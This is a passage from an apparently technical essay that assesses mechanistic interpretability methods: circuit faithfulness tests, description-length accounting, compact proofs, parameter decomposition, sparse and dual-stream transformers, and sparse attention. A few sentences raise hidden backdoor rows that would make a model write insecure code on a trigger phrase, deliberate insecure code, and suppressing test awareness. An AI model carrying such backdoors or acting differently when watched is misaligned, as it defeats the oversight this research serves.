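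The two estimation methods also produced different circuits for the same task. Their component circuits had an average overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical and 0 means no shared parts. The circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56. As with Drori's 100 pruning runs, the reported circuit depends partly on how researchers search for it.

Neither property is the same as faithfulness. A model may use one mechanism for several tasks, and then a faithful circuit for one task wouldn't be specific to that task. It may also use different neurons for different sums or science questions, and then a single circuit for the whole task would be misleading even if it worked. Li and Subramani didn't study weight-sparse models, whose nodes and edges are much finer than attention heads. Those models may separate tasks better.

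Gao and colleagues apply the same set of switches to every prompt in a task, so their method can't show whether different prompts rely on different nodes. Pruning separately on different groups of prompts would show this. Their deletion test would also be more informative if they compared the damage from deleting a task's own circuit with the damage from deleting a similarly sized circuit for another task.

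### What a faithfulness test adds to the loss test

The loss test runs the explanation and checks its predictions. A faithfulness test also has to compare the explanation with what happens inside the intact model on open-ended text. For a node with the value $a$ in the intact model and the value $\hat{a}$ according to its label, one can measure

$$E = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(a-\hat{a})^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(a)}$$

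where $\mathrm{Var}(a)$ is how much the node's value varies. The error is 0 for a perfect label and 1 for a label that always predicts the average. This would catch Drori's changed nodes. A label based on the first name's gender may predict a node well in the pruned model, but it does no better than the average at the last token of the intact model, where the node's value doesn't depend on that name.

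Predicting the nodes' values correctly doesn't show how the model computes them, so the test also needs interventions like those of causal scrubbing. If a node's label predicts the same value on two texts, swapping the node's activations between them shouldn't change the model's output. Changing one node should affect later nodes as the edge labels predict. Researchers should measure the excess loss and the KL divergence after making many such swaps at once. They should also keep the normalisation at the intact model's scale, or include it in the explanation, so that the swaps can't amplify weak signals.

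The texts have to include cases where rival explanations make different predictions, such as texts with two names of the same gender. It would also help to run the whole procedure on a nonsense task. If it produces an equally convincing explanation for behaviour that the model doesn't have, its other explanations deserve little trust.

A complete explanation would avoid some of the problems with pruning. A task circuit leaves out most of the model, so its loss depends heavily on what happens to the missing nodes. If every node and edge had a label, researchers would only need to remove those labelled as having no useful function, and could test that label by removing them in random or adversarially chosen combinations. The labels of all the other nodes would have to pass the swaps, which is a harder requirement. Gao and colleagues report that their circuits don't fully meet it even for choices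 between two tokens.

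## How short an explanation has to be

A complete set of correct labels could match the model in every respect and still be of little use to a person, because it might be too long to read. Setting a limit on length requires a unit of length and a way to weigh length against accuracy.

### Bits for the explanation and bits for its errors

The description length of an explanation is the number of bits it takes to write the explanation down so completely that a computer could run it. On this measure alone, the best explanation would be an empty page. One therefore adds the bits it takes to make up for whatever the explanation fails to predict:

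$$L_{\text{total}} = L(E) + L(D \mid E)$$

Here $E$ is the explanation and $D$ is a body of text. This is a two-part code. To transmit the text to a receiver who starts with nothing, a sender first transmits the explanation, which both of them run to get the same next-token probabilities. The sender then encodes the text, using short codes for likely tokens and long codes for unlikely ones. An efficient code uses about $-\log_2 p$ bits for a token with probability $p$, so a token with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit and one with probability 1/1,024 takes 10 bits.

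The second part of the total is therefore the loss, added up over all tokens and converted from nats to bits. An excess loss of $\Delta L$ nats over $N$ tokens costs an extra $N\,\Delta L / \ln 2$ bits. For 0.05 nats and a billion tokens, that is

$$\frac{10^9 \times 0.05}{0.693} \approx 72 \text{ million bits} \approx 9 \text{ MB}$$

A more detailed explanation that removed this excess loss would be worth having if the extra detail took up less than 9 MB. Under the minimum description length principle, the best explanation is the one with the smallest total description length.

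The explanation length equivalent to 0.05 nats per token depends on the amount of text. It is only 9 kB over a million tokens, but 9 GB over a trillion. Since there is no natural amount of text to use, the principle can rank explanations but can't set a maximum length.

With a lot of text, the length test also favours explanations too long for anyone to read. Suppose each word takes 12 bits, as it would if chosen freely from 4,096 words. A ten-word label then takes 120 bits. Over a billion tokens, the label makes up for its own length if it lowers the loss by about 0.00000008 nats per token, which is far below the smallest effects of single weights that researchers can measure reliably. So the test also needs a limit on reading time.

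When a two-part code is used on text that people wrote, an explanation can score better by correcting the model's mistakes, as in the loss test. Sampling the text from the model avoids this, because the expected extra code length per token is then the KL divergence between the model and the explanation.

### A million weights among a billion

A complete description of a sparse network has to give the position and value of each nonzero weight. For a hypothetical network with a billion possible weights, of which one million are nonzero, the description has to list one million positions and one million values.

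Writing out each position separately would take about 30 bits, because $\log_2 10^9 \approx 29.9$. But the order of the list doesn't matter, so it is enough to identify one set of a million positions. With $N$ possible positions and $L_0$ nonzero weights, this takes

$$\log_2 \binom{N}{L_0} \approx L_0\left(\log_2 \frac{N}{L_0} + 1.44\right)$$

bits, or about 11.4 bits per nonzero weight. If each value takes another 16 bits, the whole network takes 27.4 million bits, or 3.4 MB.

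| Network (illustrative) | Bits per nonzero weight | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, 1 million weights | 16 | 2 MB |
| Sparse, 1 million nonzero weights among 1 billion | 27.4 | 3.4 MB |
| Dense, 1 billion weights | 16 | 2 GB |

The sparse network has a much shorter description than a dense network of the same width. Its description is longer than that of a dense network with as many nonzero weights, because it must also list the positions of those weights. The fair comparison is with a dense network that predicts equally well. If that dense network needs fewer than about 1.7 million weights, its description is shorter than the sparse network's.

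The same calculation for the four story models that Drori used to test faithfulness gives about 2.8 MB for the dense model and 1.5, 4.1 and 3.0 MB for the sparse ones, from narrowest to widest. These figures are rough and don't account for any difference in how well the models predict, but they show that a sparse model can have a longer description than a dense one in practice too.

Sparsity may make each part of a model readable on its own, even if it doesn't shorten the description of the whole model. A dense neuron with 1,000 inputs takes 16,000 bits to describe, while a sparse neuron with 20 inputs takes about 550, and a person can look at all 20 inputs.

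Sixteen bits per value may be more than some weights need. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that the more often a part of a model matters, the more precision it needs, because a rounding error does damage each time the part is used. If the damage grows with the square of the error, a part that matters four times as often needs one more bit. A part that matters a million times in a body of text would then need about 5 bits more than one that matters a thousand times. Mechanisms for rare cases could therefore have short, imprecise descriptions.

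These bits don't include any explanation of what the weights are for. Ten words for each of a million weights would come to 10 million words, or about 100 books of 100,000 words each. At 250 words a minute, reading them would take about 670 hours, or 17 working weeks. Even at 12 bits per word, the labels would take up 15 MB, more than four times as much as the network. A team could read that much, but nobody could keep it all in mind. The total would shrink only if many weights followed the same pattern. If one ten-word label could cover 100 weights, the labels would fit in one book.

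### Splitting a dense network into parts

Description length can also help decide what the parts of a network are. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) argue in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* that a neuron-by-neuron description of a network is accurate but needlessly long, and that neurons are polysemantic. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, looks for units that make the description shorter.

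The method splits the weights of a trained network into components. Each component is a full set of weights, so it can span several neurons or layers. Braun and colleagues want the components to add up to the original weights, and as few as possible to be necessary for any one input. They also want each component to be simple, which they measure by rank. A rank-one matrix reads one direction of its input and writes one direction of its output, and a rank-two matrix does this for two pairs of directions.

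Suppose there are $C$ components. The description for one input lists those that are active:

$$L(x) = \sum_{c\ \text{active}} \big(\log_2 C + \alpha\, r_c\big)$$

Here $r_c$ is the rank of component $c$, summed over all layers, and $\alpha$ is the number of bits per unit of rank. As with sparse weights, the bits encode an address and a value for each active component. With 10,000 rank-one components and 16 bits per value, giving a value for every component would take 160,000 bits, while listing only 20 active ones takes about 590.

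The formula also determines when two components should merge. Describing two active rank-one components takes 58.6 bits if they are separate and 45.3 bits if they are merged, because the merged component needs only one address. But the merged component also takes 45.3 bits on inputs that need only one half of it, where the separate component would take 29.3. If both halves are needed equally often, merging shortens the description only when an input that needs one half also needs the other at least 71 per cent of the time. Changing $\alpha$ moves this threshold. When $\alpha$ is zero, everything merges back into the original network, and when it is very large, all components keep a rank of one.

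An optimiser can't minimise this formula directly, because a component is either on the list or off it. The method therefore uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output, keeps the few with the largest estimated effects, and runs the network with only those. It then adjusts the components so that this reduced network gives the original output.

Braun and colleagues tested the method on toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew. It recovered those mechanisms with small errors in a network that stores features in superposition, in one that computes more functions than it has neurons, and in a deeper version of that second network. For a network whose weights they had set by hand, they show the best of many runs, which recovered the mechanisms only approximately.

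The method was also sensitive to how many components it kept. In the network that computes 100 functions, each input used one function on average. When the method kept an average of one component per input, some components combined two functions. Keeping 1.28 prevented most of this but split some functions across several components. Memory was a worse problem, because 10,000 components take as much memory as 10,000 copies of the network.

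Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, removed both difficulties. They replaced full-size components with subcomponents, the rank-one pieces of a single weight matrix that the later decomposition of a whole language model also uses. For a matrix of 768 by 3,072 weights, a full-size component needs about 2.4 million numbers, while a subcomponent needs 3,840. They also stopped choosing the number of active pieces in advance. A small trained network instead predicts the importance $g$ of each subcomponent for each input, between 0 and 1, and the method multiplies the subcomponent by

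$$m = g + (1-g)\,r$$

where $r$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always stays intact, while one with an importance of 0 can end up at any strength. Training lowers the importances as far as it can without letting these random changes alter the output.

The stochastic method found the known mechanisms in every earlier toy network it was tested on, and in two harder ones where the original method worked poorly. The tradeoff is that it doesn't directly find mechanisms that span several layers. Someone has to group the subcomponents afterwards, which was easy in the toy networks because the right groups were known.

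### What decomposition achieves on a language model

The decomposition of a 67-million-parameter language model by Bushnaq and colleagues uses a later version of this method. Besides random ablations, training includes an adversary that searches for harmful ones. It also includes a new penalty, because low rank is an imperfect measure of simplicity. Some rank-one subcomponents seemed to do two unrelated jobs, depending on whether their input was positive or negative. In a theoretical construction, one rank-one matrix can combine eight separate circuits.

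The penalty grows slightly faster than the number of tokens at which a subcomponent matters. A subcomponent that matters at 512 tokens gets a penalty of $512 \times \log_2 513$, or about 4,610. Two that each matter at 256 tokens get a combined penalty of about 4,100, so the penalty favors splitting a subcomponent that does two jobs into two.

The result is 9,972 working subcomponents, of which an average of 205 matter at each token. Listing 205 out of 9,972 takes about 2,700 bits, or 340 bytes. This is a very short description of what the model does at a token, by the measure the method tries to minimise.

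The explanation is short partly because it leaves out the subcomponents themselves. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that the sender has to transmit them only once, so they make up a negligible share of the message when the body of text is large enough. That is right for compressing data, but someone who wants to understand the whole model has to read them. Each subcomponent of an attention matrix contains 1,536 numbers, and each subcomponent of an MLP matrix contains 3,840. All 9,972 together contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, compared with 28 million weights in the matrices they describe. The description of the whole model is therefore not much shorter than the weights, and may be longer.

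The count also leaves out the network that predicts which subcomponents matter. The dimensions that Bushnaq and colleagues list imply that this network has about 540 million weights, roughly 19 times as many as the matrices it helps to explain. Its inputs include the model's real activations at later tokens, so it couldn't be part of an explanation used to predict the next token. Labels would have to replace it. At ten words per subcomponent, they would total about 100,000 words, the length of one book, which is encouraging if ten words are enough.

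Even then, the explanation would be incomplete. Bushnaq and colleagues call the length of the parameters in use "merely a proxy measure" for the length of the computation. Their graphs show how strongly one subcomponent influences another, but nobody can compute the model's output from the graph alone. They also say the field has no principled way to measure how simple a subcomponent's computation is.

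Tests against other methods gave mixed results. The decomposition needed fewer active parts than transcoders at the same loss when the researchers trained each with its usual objective, but it had no clear advantage when they trained them all with the same objectives. Yan and colleagues tried the original version of the method on single matrices of other models, and had to change its training objective to get its loss close enough to the intact model's for a fair comparison of circuits.

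Bushnaq and colleagues also edited the model by changing the output of one subcomponent that helps complete emoticons, so that the model would continue a colon with "o". The edit worked, which supports their account of what this subcomponent does. But they picked the example because few subcomponents seemed to be involved, and ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples had fewer side effects than this edit.

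### Shorter proofs from better understanding

We can also measure an explanation by what it helps to prove. A performance bound is a guarantee such as "this model is right on at least 95 per cent of inputs". Running the model on every input proves the best possible bound, but that proof is usually impossibly long. At the other extreme, proving that the model is right on at least 0 per cent of inputs takes no work. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that a better understanding of the model should allow a shorter proof of a good bound. They measure a proof's length mainly by the number of arithmetic operations needed to compute the bound.

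They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP block, to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. The models are right 99.92 per cent of the time on average. The head pays more attention to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention relative to the other numbers by about 3.4, so for the input 10, 40, 12, 42, the head gives about 92 per cent of its attention to 42.

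There are 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to check them all and compare the result with shorter proofs:

| What the proof uses | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No understanding, every input checked | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| The separate paths through the model | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| The full account of attention and copying | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |

The second proof is about 4 million times shorter than the first because it checks only inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Gross and colleagues show that if the model is right on every simplified version of an input, it is also right on the input itself. The third proof is even shorter, but it assumes that small departures from the account always do the most harm possible, so it guarantees less.

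One detail of the third proof shows how understanding improves a bound. Suppose two parts of a model depend on the same number. For some values of this number, the first part adds 5 to a score and the second subtracts 5, and for other values the reverse happens, so the total is always 0. A proof that takes the worst case of each part separately gives a total of −10. Moving the shared dependence into one of the two parts before taking the worst case gives the correct total. Without this step, the proof is about the same length, but its guarantee falls from 70.2 to 34.9 per cent.

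Accurate explanations also gave better bounds than inaccurate ones of equal length. Some of the proofs treat the head's attention scores as following a single pattern, and the guarantee tended to be higher for models in which this was closer to the truth. But the relationship was loose, accounting for only 41 per cent of the variation between models even for the type of proof where it was clearest.

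*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to assess the accuracy and simplicity of any mechanistic explanation, whatever method produced it. This is attractive because a vague explanation can't help prove anything. But proof length differs from explanation length, because a proof could be quick for a computer to check and still be hard for a person to follow.

The method also seems unlikely to work for language models. Gross and colleagues identify small errors with no visible pattern as the main obstacle. When they simplified the attention scores directly, the error was small. When they simplified each of the underlying matrices and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, their limit on the total error was orders of magnitude above the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. For example, 100 errors of 0.01 add up to about 0.1 if their signs are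 random, but to 1 in the worst case. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. A model with many layers has far more of these errors.

The toy task also has a one-line definition of the right answer. The method could bound a language model's loss instead of its accuracy, but the right next token often depends on a fact that no short rule contains.

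### A network full of facts

If a model has learned millions of unrelated facts, it may have no short description. Lillicrap and Kording raised this objection in *What Does It Mean to Understand a Neural Network?* (2019), and *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, a 2025 article in AI Frontiers, made a similar argument against mechanistic interpretability as a whole.

Suppose a model knows 10 million facts, and each has one of 1,000 equally likely answers. Recording each answer takes about 10 bits, so recording all of them takes about 12.5 MB. Some tables of facts have patterns that allow a shorter description, but most do not. There are $2^n$ possible tables of $n$ bits and fewer than $2^{n-9}$ descriptions that are at least 10 bits shorter, so fewer than 1 table in 500 can be shortened by that much.

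This is correct for arbitrary facts, but real facts are not completely arbitrary. Someone who knows that a town is in France can guess its language and currency. The weights also limit how long an explanation has to be, because they are already a complete description of the model. A network that fits in 3.4 MB can't contain 12.5 MB of independent facts. The argument therefore shows only that an explanation may not be much shorter than the weights.

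One reply is to separate facts from procedures. The explanation would contain a short account of how the model looks up facts, and a long table of those facts that nobody has to read in full. For example, the bigram table in OpenAI's weight-sparse models would take up 8.4 MB at 16 bits per entry, but one sentence explains all of it.

That works because the designers gave the table a fixed format, which the facts a model learns in its ordinary weights don't have. Braun and colleagues suggest that even a fact spread over several layers, such as "the sky is blue", corresponds to a single component, which one could remove without affecting inputs that don't use the fact. If so, a reader could skip facts irrelevant to a question. But the toy networks in their experiments didn't store facts about the world. The language model's 9,972 subcomponents are also probably too few for each fact to have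 its own, so many facts would have to share subcomponents or consist of combinations of them.

The line between facts and procedures is also unclear, but description length gives a useful way to draw it. English past tenses, for example, follow a rule with many exceptions. Suppose a model knows the past tenses of 10,000 verbs. Listing them at 20 bits each takes 200,000 bits. If the rule "add -ed" takes 200 bits and there are 200 exceptions, each exception takes 13.3 bits to identify the verb and 20 bits for its form. The rule and exceptions together take about 6,900 bits, so the explanation should include the rule as a procedure and the exceptions as a table.

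Separating facts from procedures reduces what people have to read, but for safety a program still has to check every row of the table, because the table can contain harmful rules as well as facts. One of its 10 million rows might make the model write insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears, and that row would add almost nothing to the table's length.

### Reading only what one answer needs

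Another reply is to count only what someone must read to answer one question. In the decomposed language model, 205 subcomponents matter at a token. If each label were ten words long, reading them all would take about eight minutes (about 2,050 words). That is a lot for one token, but reasonable for investigating a single surprising output.

This count is easy to cheat. Bushnaq and colleagues give an example in which each text in the training data has its own component, which reproduces the model's output on that text and is inactive on all others. A final component makes up the difference between their sum and the original weights. Explaining any output then requires only one component, which takes just 20 bits to identify among a million. No description could do much better by this count, but the components are only a lookup table and don't explain how the model works.

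Counting the total length would expose the trick, because there are a million components to write down. Bushnaq and colleagues rule it out with a different requirement: removing any combination of the inactive components must leave the output unchanged. The invented components fail this test, since leaving some of the others switched on would disrupt the one that is supposed to be active. The same requirement should let researchers combine explanations of single outputs into explanations of broader behaviour. But the search for harmful combinations showed that the published decomposition meets it only partly.

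How much someone has to read also depends on the question. Explaining why the model wrote a particular word involves one text, but determining whether it will ever write insecure code on purpose involves all texts, so the answer depends on every part that could contribute to such code. In a weight-sparse model, a program can look for these parts by following the nonzero weights backwards from the output. If every node has 20 incoming edges and no two paths overlap, three steps back reach 8,420 edges. Five steps would reach about 3.4 million, more than three times as many as the illustrative sparse network contains, so the paths would have to overlap. The reader could soon need most of the model's description to answer the question about insecure code.

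## Sparse residual channels and sparse versions of dense models

Tracing connections backwards soon leads to most of a model because all its layers write to the same residual stream. A neuron may read only 20 channels, but each channel holds the sum of what earlier layers added to it. There would be much less to trace if most channels were zero at any given token, but training with sparse weights doesn't make them zero.

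### Why sparse weights leave the stream full

In the weight-sparse models of Gao and colleagues, each block can write to at most a quarter of the residual channels at a token. But the stream keeps everything, and a model with eight layers has 16 blocks. If each block wrote to a random quarter of the channels, the share that no block had touched by the end would be

$$0.75^{16} \approx 0.01$$

or about 20 of the 2,048 channels, and the token's embedding may have filled some of those already. Real blocks don't write at random, but the stream is in fact rarely exactly zero.

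Counting zeros would therefore reveal little, so Gao and colleagues use kurtosis, which measures how much a set of values is dominated by rare extremes. For values $x$ with an average of $\mu$, it is

$$\text{kurtosis} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(x-\mu)^4\big]}{\big(\mathbb{E}\big[(x-\mu)^2\big]\big)^2}$$

A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. If one value in 100 is 10 and the rest are 0, the kurtosis is 98. Randomly shifting each value up or down by 0.1 lowers the kurtosis only to 96, although none of the values is now zero. So high kurtosis means that large values are rare, but it doesn't measure how many channels someone would have to explain at a token.

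Kurtosis rises as the weights become sparser, so sparse weights do push the residual stream toward sparsity. Gao and colleagues also used a form of normalisation that keeps zeros at zero. The more common form subtracts the average from every channel, which would make most zeros nonzero.

A small value in the residual stream can matter later even if the next block doesn't read it. Each block reads only the quarter of the channels with the largest values, so it doesn't read a channel at 0.1 if enough others are larger. But if three later blocks each add 0.3, the channel reaches 1.0 and another block may read it, and a full explanation of the 1.0 has to include the original 0.1.

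A stricter limit on activations may not help. Gao and colleagues found that some limit improved the tradeoff between good predictions and small circuits, but too strict a limit made it worse. They limited what blocks read, compute and write, not the residual stream itself, so the result doesn't show how well a model with a sparse residual stream would work.

### Active channels, connected channels and separate groups

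"Sparse channels" can refer to different designs. In one, a model with 2,048 channels allows only 50 to be nonzero at each token, with a different 50 at the next. This would shorten the explanation of a single prediction, but every neuron could still connect to all 2,048 channels.

A model might instead connect each neuron to only 20 channels, as weight-sparse transformers nearly do. This limit holds on any text because the weights are fixed. It shortens the list of edges, but all 2,048 channels may still be active at once.

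Designers can also divide the channels into groups and restrict which components can write to each group, which makes it easier to tell where a value came from. But all the channels in a group may still be active, and the connections within it may be dense.

### The Sparse Transformer

The Sparse Transformer of Korznikov and colleagues has few active neurons but an ordinary, dense residual stream. Each of its five layers has 8,192 MLP neurons, while the residual stream has only 256 channels. At every token, each MLP block keeps its eight largest neuron values and sets the rest to zero. Attention works as usual. Every neuron can read from and write to all 256 channels, so the MLP blocks contain about 21 million weights, and training doesn't force any of them to zero.

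The training text was TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. After about 4.9 billion tokens, the model had a validation loss of 1.466 nats. A model with no limit on active neurons reached the same loss with one-eighth as many neurons. Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models in all and found that the loss roughly followed

$$L = 1.696\,M^{-0.038}\,K^{-0.015}$$

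where $M$ is the number of neurons per residual channel and $K$ is the number that may be active. Lowering $K$ from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3 per cent, and making the MLP blocks 2.3 times wider brings it back down.

Korznikov and colleagues tested how readable the neurons are by having a language model describe 100 of them, chosen at random. For each neuron, the language model then used only the description to judge which of 20 new passages activated the neuron, as half of them did. It was right 86.6 per cent of the time, compared with 60.5 per cent for neurons from the dense model of equal loss. Neurons from a dense model with just as many neurons scored 66.7 per cent, so the extra width explains only a small part of the improvement. The researchers also examined 20 random neurons themselves and found a recognisable concept for each, such as loud noises or the lesson a character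 learns at the end of a story.

This score is much better than the usual result for neurons, but it doesn't measure what share of the model has been labelled. It is an average accuracy, not a count of neurons that passed, and it covers only 100 of the model's 40,960 neurons (0.24 per cent). False alarms are also a problem because the average neuron is active at only 1 token in 1,024, the same rate as the latents whose written descriptions failed to reproduce a layer of Pythia. If the descriptions were wrong on 13.4 per cent of both active and silent cases, they would give about 1,100 false alarms and only 7 correct detections per layer at every token.

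The limit of eight active neurons makes exact labels harder to write. A neuron with a value of 0.3 stays on if seven others in its layer have higher values, but not if eight do. An exact label therefore has to account for how the neuron's value ranks against the others, as well as whether its concept is present.

Korznikov and colleagues did not run the descriptions in place of the neurons, so the excess loss is unknown. They extracted circuits for 16 prompts. For "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 98 per cent. With all but 11 neurons set to zero, it keeps 95 per cent of that probability, and removing only those 11 cuts the probability to about a fifth.

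Some circuits are less clear. When the right word is "mirror", three neurons can produce the prediction, but removing them leaves 90 per cent of the probability, so other neurons must be able to produce it too. The prompts were also all easy for the model. It gave the right word a probability of at least 81 per cent in each case, while its loss corresponds to a typical probability of 23 per cent. The attention heads stayed active throughout, and the circuits don't explain them.

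Korznikov and colleagues offer the model as a source of "ground truth" for testing interpretability methods. By this they mean that researchers can identify exactly which eight neurons produced an MLP block's output and what each contributed. Researchers must still interpret what those neurons mean and how attention and MLP blocks combine to make a prediction.

Because the neurons are known, faithfulness can be tested in a way that isn't possible with an ordinary language model. Korznikov and colleagues trained a transcoder to imitate one MLP block, with the same number of units and the same limit of eight. Its error was about 1 per cent of the variation in the block's output. But when they matched each real neuron with the most similar unit in the transcoder, the average cosine similarity was 0.71 for output weights and 0.56 for input weights (angles of about 45 and 56 degrees). A sparse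 autoencoder had an error of about 4 per cent and a similarity of 0.46 for output weights. A substitute can therefore reproduce a layer's output almost perfectly using noticeably different parts, even on real sentences.

Ten-word labels for all the neurons would fill about four 100,000-word books. Only 40 neurons are active at any one token, and their labels would fill about a page. But the 21 million MLP weights and all of attention would still need explaining, and Korznikov and colleagues labelled no edges.

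They also acknowledge that the neurons mostly capture surface grammar, the states of characters and simple story conventions. They write that a model of this size can't represent abstract reasoning, knowledge of the world or long-range dependencies. Its neurons may be easy to describe partly because the stories are simple.

### The Dual-Stream Transformer

Kerce and Fox (2026), in *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, split the residual stream into two vectors that add up to the usual one:

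$$x = x_t + x_e$$

The token stream $x_t$ starts as the token's embedding, and only attention writes to it. The context stream $x_e$ starts at zero, and only MLP blocks write to it, so one can tell which kind of block made a given contribution. The separation is weaker when the model reads the streams, because queries, keys and MLP blocks all use the sum of the two. Only the values that attention copies come from the token stream alone.

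The model also divides its 516 channels into six groups of 86, one per attention head. An ordinary matrix for computing values would have 516 × 516 = 266,256 weights, with connections between all the groups. In the strictest version, each group connects only to itself, which leaves a sixth of the weights. The version Kerce and Fox recommend uses a table of 6 by 6 numbers in attention:

$$y_{k,i} = \sum_{h=1}^{6} W_{kh}\, x_{h,i}$$

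Here $x_{h,i}$ is channel $i$ of group $h$. If $W_{53}$ is 0.5, half of each channel in group 3 goes to the matching channel in group 5. A person can read the 36 numbers as a table of how strongly the heads feed one another.

The Dual-Stream Transformer separates its residual stream but doesn't limit how many channels are active at a token, so it isn't sparse in that sense. Its zero weights are connections that the designers ruled out in advance. In the recommended version, the query and key matrices and the MLP blocks remain dense.

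| Connections between groups | Loss (nats) | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 2.42 | |
| 6 × 6 tables in attention, dense MLP blocks | 2.48 | 0.06 |
| None in attention, dense MLP blocks | 2.50 | 0.08 |
| None in attention or MLP blocks | 2.62 | 0.20 |

Kerce and Fox describe the largest increase in loss as 8 per cent, but an increase of 0.20 nats means 22 per cent higher perplexity. All four models in the table already have two streams, so the table doesn't show how much splitting the stream raises the loss. In a separate comparison, with a larger vocabulary and less training, splitting it raised the loss by 0.09 nats.

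To check that the streams do different work, Kerce and Fox set each to zero in a trained model. The loss rose from 2.85 to 3.89 nats without the token stream and to 3.12 without the context stream. The model evidently uses both streams, but this test reveals little about what either one contains. Filling the token stream with random embeddings gave a loss of 3.65, which is less damage than zeroing it caused, although Kerce and Fox write that it does more.

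Another experiment, which comes closer to a loss test, multiplies all attention scores by 16. Each head then attends almost entirely to one token, so the experiment tests the simple description "this head selects one token". The loss of the recommended version rose from 1.84 to 2.14 nats. The model still produced sensible text, which Kerce and Fox take as evidence that it has learned discrete algorithms. But an excess of 0.30 nats is large for an explanation, and the version with dense connections did nearly as well, going from 1.80 to 2.16. The test also relied on the model's own queries and keys to choose the token.

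Nobody labelled the channels or edges of this model. The nearest thing to a label is a result for one attention head in the version with no connections between groups in attention. In 48.3 per cent of cases, this head attends most strongly to the noun that a pronoun refers to, compared with 25 to 30 per cent for the best heads in the dense version. The label "finds what the pronoun refers to" would still be wrong for this head more than half the time.

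The tables for all six layers contain only 432 numbers, but the query and key matrices have about 3.2 million weights, and the MLP blocks would need an explanation too. Kerce and Fox acknowledge that their design alone doesn't make the model transparent. They also acknowledge that training on school materials for children probably made readable structure easier to learn.

### Bridges from a dense model to a sparse one

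Designing a new model does not explain what existing models do. Experiments by Korznikov and colleagues suggest why explaining them is hard. They compressed one sparse MLP block into a dense one with an eighth as many neurons. Each dense neuron drew 80 per cent of its activity from about 150 of the original neurons. One dense neuron combined original neurons that respond to "own", "they", "together" and "upon", which are each followed by different kinds of words. Recovering a readable model from a dense one requires undoing this mixing without knowing the original parts.

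Gao and colleagues tried to do so by training a weight-sparse model alongside an already trained dense model. A bridge before every attention and MLP block translates between the two models' residual streams. One half of the bridge applies a linear map to the dense model's channels and keeps only the largest values, which gives the sparse model's channels. The other half is a linear map back to the dense model's channels. The bridge works like a sparse autoencoder whose features are the sparse model's residual channels.

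Besides the usual next-token loss, the training penalizes errors in translating between the two models in either direction. It also uses mixed runs, in which one model computes the first few blocks, a bridge translates the result, and the other model computes the rest. It penalizes these runs when their final prediction differs from the dense model's. A four-layer model has eight blocks, so there are $2^8 = 256$ ways to assign them to the two models. The training covers only runs with a single switch, which make up fewer than 20 of the 256.

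Gao and colleagues then tested whether a change to one readable channel in the sparse model has the expected effect in the dense one. If the channel has the value $a$ on the actual prompt and $a'$ on a contrasting prompt, they add

$$\Delta h = s\,\rho\,(a' - a)\,g$$

to the dense model's stream at each token. The vector $g$ is the bridge's translation of the channel, $\rho$ corrects for the different scales of the two streams, and $s$ is a strength between 0 and 1.

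One test used a channel that records whether a string began with a single or a double quotation mark. The prompt contained a double-quoted string. When the researchers moved the channel towards its single-quote value, the dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quotation mark rose steeply.

The other test used a channel that is strongly negative on lines beginning with `if`, `while` or `except`, all of which should end in a colon. The prompt ended in `return True`, which should be followed by a new line. Moving the channel towards its value after `while True` made the dense model more likely to write a colon, but the effect was weaker.

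These preliminary results show that reading a sparse model can help locate meaningful directions in a dense one. They are weaker evidence about how the dense model computes those directions. Researchers can also steer a model without a theory of the computation, using a vector derived from two contrasting prompts, as in Google DeepMind's example of suppressing test awareness. The bridges match the two models at certain points, but between those points a dense block could reach the same result through different steps.

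At best, a bridge makes the contents of the dense stream readable at each block, but it does not explain the dense weights. Neither steering test measures what share has been labelled or runs an explanation on open-ended text. A complete account must explain the sparse model and the bridges, then show that the dense model works in the same way. Gao and colleagues suggest saving computing power by training bridged models only on important behaviours, such as deception or refusal, but this would leave ordinary text uncovered.

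### Removing attention edges from existing models

*Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* describes a method that changes the dense model itself by adding a gate between every pair of positions in each attention head. The gate from position $i$ to an earlier position $j$ opens with probability $\sigma(q_i \cdot k_j)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which converts the score $q_i \cdot k_j$ to a value between 0 and 1. A score of −5, for example, gives a probability of 0.7 per cent. When the gate is closed, the head can't copy anything from position $j$ to position $i$.

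Further training then minimises the expected number of open gates while holding the loss at a chosen target. The training puts more weight on prediction when the loss is above the target and more weight on closing gates when it is below.

| Model | Loss before | Loss after | Attention edges left |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.48 | 3.501 | 0.22% |
| OLMo-7B | 2.24 | 2.287 | 0.44% |

The researchers say the models keep their original loss, but the target losses were slightly higher than the originals. OLMo's loss rose by 0.047 nats, which raises its perplexity by about 5 per cent. That is a small increase for a 7-billion-parameter model that has lost more than 99 per cent of its edges.

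The remaining edges are few enough to list. The experiment ran GPT-2 on 64 tokens at a time, so an average position could attend to about 32 of them. If the 0.22 per cent refers to those possible edges, each token has about 10 open edges across all 144 heads. This sparsity holds on ordinary web text, so it is one of the few results here that apply beyond chosen tasks.

A closed gate doesn't fully disconnect two positions, though, because the model applies the gates after computing the softmax over all positions. Suppose the one open position has an exponentiated score of 10. If the exponentiated scores of the closed positions add up to 10, the open one gets an attention weight of 0.5, and if they add up to 30, it gets 0.25. The closed positions therefore still affect how much the head copies from the open one, even though the head copies nothing from them.

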